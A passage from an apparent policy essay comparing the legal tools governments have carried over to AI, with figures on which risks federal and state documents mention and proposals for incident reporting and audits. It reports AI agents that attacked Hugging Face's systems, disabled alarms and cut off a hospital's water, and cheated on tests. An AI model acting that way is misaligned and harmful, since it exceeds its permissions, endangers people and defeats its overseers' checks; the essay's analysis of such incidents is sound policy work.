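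Ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, on 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), by a law firm, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

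An outside audit is another old tool. American companies that sell shares to the public have needed independent auditors since the 1930s, and "internal controls" is an accounting term for procedures that prevent errors and fraud. Accountants check a company's books against detailed rules, and New York's bias auditors at least have a ratio to calculate. For AI companies, the government has in effect chosen audits before defining what the auditors should look for. The auditors are due to start work a month before the minimum standards are due, and there is no agreed measure of misalignment for those standards to use.

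The accord also suggests that the supply of policy tools explains only part of what governments do. Audits were just as available in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as in 2026, but by 2026 several companies' agents had attacked real computers. The dates don't prove that the attacks led to the accord, but the attacks made it much harder to argue that the danger was hypothetical. Even so, the federal government asked companies for promises instead of imposing duties as SB 1047 would have, and a company that breaks such a promise doesn't face the fines that a statute could set.

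### Proposals to report causes as well as injuries

Arnold and Llerena propose changing what triggers a report. A company would report whatever is most likely to improve the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, or a failure of safety measures. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but a company wouldn't have to prove either. These rules would have covered the break-in as soon as OpenAI knew about it. To keep the burden small, companies could file most reports at regular intervals and send urgent notices only for the worst events. Agencies would have the power to refine the rules and investigate.

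Reporting duties are familiar from other industries, but this proposal redesigns the existing tool around an event that it missed. If the trigger for reporting is broad, however, officials could receive hundreds of reports about agents cheating on tests, which METR has found to be common, and overlook a serious one.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, is more favourable to SB 53. It describes the law as a first step meant to produce evidence for later laws, at a time when officials might act too early and entrench bad rules or act too late. It says that risks once considered hypothetical have become documented concerns, and it calls on California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. By the report's own standard, the law did poorly in July, because the most useful evidence was what companies and outside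 researchers chose to publish.

Other proposals address why the agents behaved as they did. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he didn't regret opposing it and wanted a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. He blames this method for the break-in. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents of misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones. Investigators, ideally independent of the company, would ask what "motives" lay behind an agent's actions and how training and the conditions of use produced them.

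Governments have long investigated air crashes in this way, but METR has changed the question to suit misalignment. Its work at OpenAI took three researchers six days and about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

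## What the cases share and where they differ

The six tools that governments have used on AI all depend on things an official or a court can check. None requires knowing what an AI was trying to do, which is what METR asked about OpenAI's agents.

| Tool | What people built it for | Who carried it to AI, and what they stood to gain | What a danger must look like | What dropped out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
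| Data protection law | Government files on citizens | Regulators such as Italy's Garante, which could gain a larger role, and campaigners who specialise in privacy complaints | Somebody processes information about an identifiable person | What chatbots write to children and vulnerable adults; harm without personal data |
| Anti-discrimination law | Unfair treatment at work | New York's city council, after researchers had found biased software; auditors gained a market afterwards | Outcomes differ between listed groups | Age and disability in New York's audits; harm that affects everyone equally |
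| Product safety law | Unsafe goods, and trade barriers between European countries | The European Commission, whose legal powers lay mainly in the single market | A product with an intended purpose | General-purpose models, until late in the negotiations; at first, the people AI systems affect |
| Product liability | Injuries from defective goods | Lawyers with experience of asbestos and social media cases, who could win money for clients and themselves | An injured person, a defect and a causal link | Near misses; harm too large for a company to pay for |
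| Export controls | Rivals' access to militarily useful goods | Trade officials and security analysts, some of whom gained White House posts | A foreigner obtains an item that fits a technical description | What models do in American hands |
| Compute reporting | Identifying AI models that might be dangerous | Researchers worried about catastrophic risks, some of whom gained influence in government | A training run above a set size | Small models; what any model is trying to do |

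### Who brought each tool to AI

Most people who promoted compute reporting began with a danger and then looked for a tool. Privacy regulators and injury lawyers came closer to starting with the tool, because they already worked with data protection law and product liability, respectively.

Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the work on compute, also paid for research unrelated to any policy tool. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, a member of its staff divides its grants on the risks of advanced AI into two parts, one of which went to research on preventing misalignment. Research on AI policy also often starts with problems before turning to solutions. *Advanced AI Governance*, a long review of the field, begins with work that clarifies the problem, and its subtitle lists "problems" before "options" and "proposals".

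If somebody showed that training compute no longer indicated danger, most of these people would presumably look for another measure. The Garante couldn't replace data protection law in the same way, because it has no powers without it. In that respect it is more like a member of an instrument constituency, although it also has a legal duty to enforce that law.

The contrast has exceptions. Researchers found biased software before New York required audits, and the European Commission had to consider its treaty powers. The people behind export controls were already worried about China, though they then had to search for a part of AI to control.

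Starting from the danger seems to have mainly affected when someone restated it. During its own proceedings, the Garante turned a worry about harmful conversations into findings about age checks. The researchers who promoted compute reporting kept the evasion of human control in their papers, and it reached Biden's order intact. BIS restated the danger almost a year later, when it had to justify a rule under a defence statute.

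Compute reporting still relied on a number that an official can check, like the ratio of hiring rates or a chip's speed. Nobody attached to an old law imposed this on the researchers, who wanted a rule that a company could apply to itself before training began. Some of what looks like the influence of ready-made tools may therefore come from a general requirement of law, that people should be able to tell in advance whether a duty applies to them. That requirement would put misalignment at a disadvantage even if governments designed every tool from scratch.

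### Which dangers federal documents mention

If ready-made tools help get dangers onto the agenda, officials should mention dangers that fit existing law more often than those that don't. The best figures for checking this come from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which records which of 24 risks are mentioned in each of 684 US federal documents about AI. The documents come from the AGORA database, date from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, and include proposals as well as laws, orders and guidance. A document counts as treating a risk in detail only if it sets out specific measures, usually in a paragraph or more.

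| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail | Share in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22.0% |
| Governance that fails to keep up with AI | 267 | 107 | 40.1% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 251 | 41 | 16.3% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26.1% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 32.5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 42.5% |
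| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5.3% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Interactions among AI agents | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |

Nearly half of the documents mention the security of AI systems, and 27% mention privacy. Fewer than 6% mention AI pursuing its own goals, the category that includes misalignment.

Hung and colleagues suggest that risks that match "established regulatory categories", such as privacy and security, get more mentions and are more likely to get detailed treatment. Their figures support the first claim much better than the second. Fewer documents mention misaligned goals than mention privacy, but 26.3% of those that mention misaligned goals treat them in detail, compared with 26.1% for privacy and 22% for security.

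This is a little surprising. If the main difficulty were the lack of a remedy, officials would probably mention misalignment fairly often and have nothing to propose. Perhaps only specialists raise it, and they already have a proposal. The percentage is also sensitive to how documents are classified, because it rests on only ten of them. If two of the ten had counted as brief mentions instead, it would be 21% (8 of 38).

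Several other figures don't fit a simple solution-first account. Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964, yet only 87 documents mention unfair discrimination by AI. American antitrust law dates from 1890, and 21 documents mention the concentration of power, although that category is wider than monopoly. Federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of their major projects since 1970, but environmental harm gets the same number of mentions as misaligned goals. Officials do write about a lack of adequate tools, since 267 documents mention governance failing to keep up with AI.

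The figures are hard to interpret because AGORA leaves out most general laws. A low count can mean that officials neglected a danger or that they thought existing law was dealing with it. If an old law already covers biased hiring software, officials may see less need for a new document about it, so having a ready-made tool would lower the count. Finance may be an example. In a survey of 272 experts, the median rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad group of risks mention finance. Hung and colleagues point out that finance is already heavily regulated. For misalignment, neglect is the more likely explanation, since few general laws address it.

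The coding has limits too. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, coded the documents after the project's researchers had compared several models with human experts on six of them. MIT, which runs the project, warns that the model tended to overstate coverage in documents that used the language of governance, which may have inflated the figure of 267. MIT's possible explanations for the overall pattern include the availability of legal or technical frameworks, but also that officials may have been discussing some topics for longer. The study also gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order.

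The documents end about six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Only nine of them mention the risks of AI agents interacting with each other. In July, about 1,200 agents interacted with each other without permission.

### Why privacy did better than other concerns

An earlier study, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023), looked more closely at why some concerns lead to proposals. Schiff coded more than 4,100 paragraphs in 63 documents on AI strategy that the federal government had selected from 2016 to 2020. Ethics came up in 57 documents but was the main theme in only 12, while innovation was the main theme in 40.

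Schiff explains this partly with two of Kingdon's tests for a lasting proposal. Privacy seemed technically fixable, since engineers can encrypt records or remove names from them. Inequality has no such fix, and proposed remedies such as redistributive taxes conflict with values many American officials hold. Schiff adds that agencies interpret broad ethical goals in terms of their usual work. The road safety agency, for example, was comfortable dealing with crashes and hacking of self-driving cars but had no obvious way to address inequality across society.

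The privacy case is close to the solution-first idea, except that the ready-made solution was engineering more than law. The United States has no general federal data protection law like the GDPR. A 1974 statute governs federal agencies' own records, but it is much narrower.

Schiff also suggests that not every restatement is regrettable, because turning a broad ethical concern into routine engineering may be a necessary step towards acting on it. For example, encrypting records probably does more for a hospital's patients than publishing a statement about dignity.

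Schiff coded the documents alone and offers these explanations as possibilities. Artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, came up too rarely to be included as a problem in the main analysis. Technical feasibility may help explain this too, but so may the state of the technology, since ChatGPT did not yet exist.

Misalignment is even harder to find in what states have published. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the reports of 18 state committees on AI with 65 research documents about AI's risks. AI pursuing its own goals appears in 48% of the research documents and in none of the state reports. Privacy appears in 44% of the state reports. Unfair discrimination appears in 61% of the state reports and 63% of the research documents.

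The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The research documents were included because they classify AI's risks, whereas many committees were also looking for ways to use AI in state government or to attract business. But a committee with those aims could still have mentioned misalignment, which could affect an agency that uses AI agents.

Unfair discrimination is the most common risk in the state reports but ranks much lower in the federal documents. Discrimination law was available at both levels, so its availability can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that the federal documents deal much more with defence and research.

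### Other explanations for the gap

Misalignment may get little attention because the evidence for it has been weak. If so, attention should grow as evidence accumulates, even if nobody offers a new tool. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047 when he asked for AI risk management "rooted in science and fact". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that a high standard of evidence leads officials to neglect dangers that are hard to measure or have never happened before. For example, the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches encouraged engineers to discount warnings before the 1986 launch that destroyed it.

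Scientific uncertainty explains some of the history well. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both came after researchers had shown in experiments that models could deceive the people testing them. But this explanation doesn't account for how rarely environmental harm is mentioned, because a data centre's electricity use is far easier to measure than a model's aims. It is also hard to separate from the solution-first account, since the same measurement can help a scientist establish a danger and a lawyer write a rule.

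Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence is itself a reason to regulate. They distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Food law has both, since it bans some ingredients and requires nutrition labels. Compute reporting is closer to a nutrition label, and a government can require it to find out whether stricter rules are necessary.

Another possible cause is a shortage of incidents before 2026. If that was the obstacle, mentions of misalignment should have risen sharply after the break-in at Hugging Face, even though the legal tools were the same as in June. Earlier incidents had little effect of this kind. By 2020 there had been wrongful arrests based on face recognition and fatal crashes of self-driving cars, but Schiff found that only 10 of the 63 documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest. Four times as many mentioned events such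 as technical advances or AI's victories at games like Go. Legislators had also written loss of control into law before the break-in.

Repeating Hung and colleagues' count on documents from the second half of 2026 would test this. A large rise in mentions of AI pursuing its own goals would support the explanation based on incidents. If the rise came almost entirely in the security weaknesses category, that would suggest officials had fitted the event to a familiar tool. State attorneys general mostly did this, but the count covers only federal documents.

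Industry lobbying would be expected to keep the dangers that are most expensive for companies off the agenda, even when existing law is well suited to them. The figures for the concentration of power fit this well, as do those for the declining value of human work, which 16 documents mention and none treats in detail. Companies also had plenty of access to the state committees. In New Jersey, Migineishvili and colleagues counted 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. Lobbying also helps explain why Colorado and New York weakened their laws even though the available techniques hadn't changed.

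This explanation fits misalignment less well. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*, and OpenAI was more willing than California to describe the company's agents as misaligned. Some critics suspect that companies like to talk about remote dangers because this distracts from present ones. If it had distracted federal officials, misaligned goals would presumably appear in more than 38 documents.

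Opponents of regulation sometimes use the solution-first idea themselves. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist". Evidence of biased hiring software contradicts him. Whether a problem is real does not depend on whether the tool used to address it existed before it was applied to AI.

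Rivalry with China should make officials describe AI's dangers as foreign and change policy as relations between the two countries change. National security comes up in 415 of the 684 documents, or 61%. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) observes that American controls on rivals' access to advanced chips coexist uneasily with domestic rules that fail to limit catastrophic risks from the same capabilities. This doesn't help decide between the explanations. Both predict it, because rivalry makes foreign users seem like the danger and export law applies only to them.

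Cases are more informative when the tool stayed the same but the description of the danger changed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept testing models, so politics had changed the official problem without changing the tool. But geopolitical rivalry can't explain the whole period, since Schiff found that geopolitics was the main theme of only four of the 63 earlier documents.

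*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that stories about AI narrow the range of policies people consider. It analyses three manifesto-style documents and finds that all of them describe AI's risks in deterministic terms, though one warns that AI could end humanity, one favours accelerating AI and one criticises the industry. On this view, two governments with identical laws could define the danger differently because their officials believed different stories. That is plausible, but the three documents can't show what officials believed.

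### Leicht on a policy window that opened too early

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) attributes the disappointing results mainly to timing. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 opened a policy window before most of the feared abilities existed, and organisations worried about advanced AI used that window to push for binding rules. Companies would bear the costs of such rules at once, while the benefits would come later and might never be visible, since they would consist of disasters that didn't happen.

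Leicht thinks this did lasting damage. Warnings about AI and engineered pathogens led some officials to see the danger as more urgent than the evidence justified, and the advocates lost credibility as a result. The fight over SB 1047 also united opponents, who could now organise more quickly against the next bill. Leicht would have preferred advocates to focus on building institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which could gain expertise and be ready when the risks became more concrete.

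In Kingdon's theory, policy windows are short, which normally favours whoever has a proposal ready. Leicht argues that a ready proposal can also fail because it comes too early, and that the failure can make the next attempt harder. A theory about the supply of tools doesn't predict either outcome.

Leicht wrote on 3 December 2024 that Biden's order was in peril, and President Trump revoked it seven weeks later. But California enacted SB 53 within ten months of Leicht's warning, and New York followed. The new laws are much weaker than SB 1047, so Leicht was right that comprehensive rules would be hard to pass. It is less clear that SB 1047 did harm, since it may have made a milder bill look reasonable. Leicht had also warned that the institutes were vulnerable to politics. They have survived, but their names no longer include the word "safety".

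Acting early can also commit a government to the wrong method. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that the EU's AI Act may do this, and predicts that the Act will be difficult to amend. The EU amended it in 2026 but kept its basis in product safety law.

### Problem-finding and the case for existing law

Hin-Yan Liu and Matthijs Maas think that AI governance focuses too much on already defined problems. In *‘Solving for X?’* (2021), they call this work necessary but insufficient and propose adding "problem-finding" to it. They distinguish four levels of work, which the case of the agent that cut off a hospital's water can illustrate.

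- Business as usual: a lawyer asks which existing law covers the loss of water.
- Puzzle-solving: legislators repair a gap in the law, such as a definition of an incident that applies only if somebody is hurt.
- Finding disruptors: researchers ask how AI undermines governance itself. Many laws look for a person who intended or neglected something, for example, and there may be no such person if an agent disables alarms on its own.
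- Charting long-term trajectories: researchers ask where all this is leading, for instance if most water companies come to depend on agents that their engineers can't overrule.

Most of what governments have done with the six tools belongs to the first two levels. Liu, Maas and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* that lawyers need a new model of how technologies such as AI disrupt the legal system as a whole.

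*Mapping AI Policy*, a guide by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), advises legislators to decide which harm to address before deciding how to regulate. It sorts AI's harms into six categories, including bias, privacy and psychological harm, but has none for misalignment. It puts SB 53 and the RAISE Act under "security threats", together with hacking and weapons. The guide says its list isn't comprehensive, but a legislator who followed its advice and began with the harm could easily miss misalignment.

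According to the same guide, privacy may be easier to deal with than other AI risks because states can adapt laws they have spent years developing. California, for example, amended its privacy law to clarify that it covers personal information in an AI system's output.

Existing law also comes with courts, staff and precedent. A judge who hears a claim about a chatbot can consult decades of decisions about defective products, and those decisions help both sides estimate their chances and settle. Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT ten days after a data breach. By comparison, Hung and colleagues found that several federal AI measures took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days. A family that has lost a child needs a remedy before researchers agree on what kind of problem AI is. *The Digital Gorilla* accepts that policymakers often succeed with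 established frameworks, but argues that AI strains them.

Looking for problems has no obvious end, and nobody has to act on the results. Schiff's study suggests that advocates must eventually turn a concern into an action an agency can take, and the agency will probably ask for a test it can apply. But the drawback of relying on existing law alone is easy to overlook, because a court or regulator collects mainly the facts that its law makes relevant.

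The response to the July break-in included both kinds of work. California could sue OpenAI under old laws without establishing why some 700 agents had joined an attack. METR's researchers investigated that question, and without them the public would know much less about it than about OpenAI's promises.
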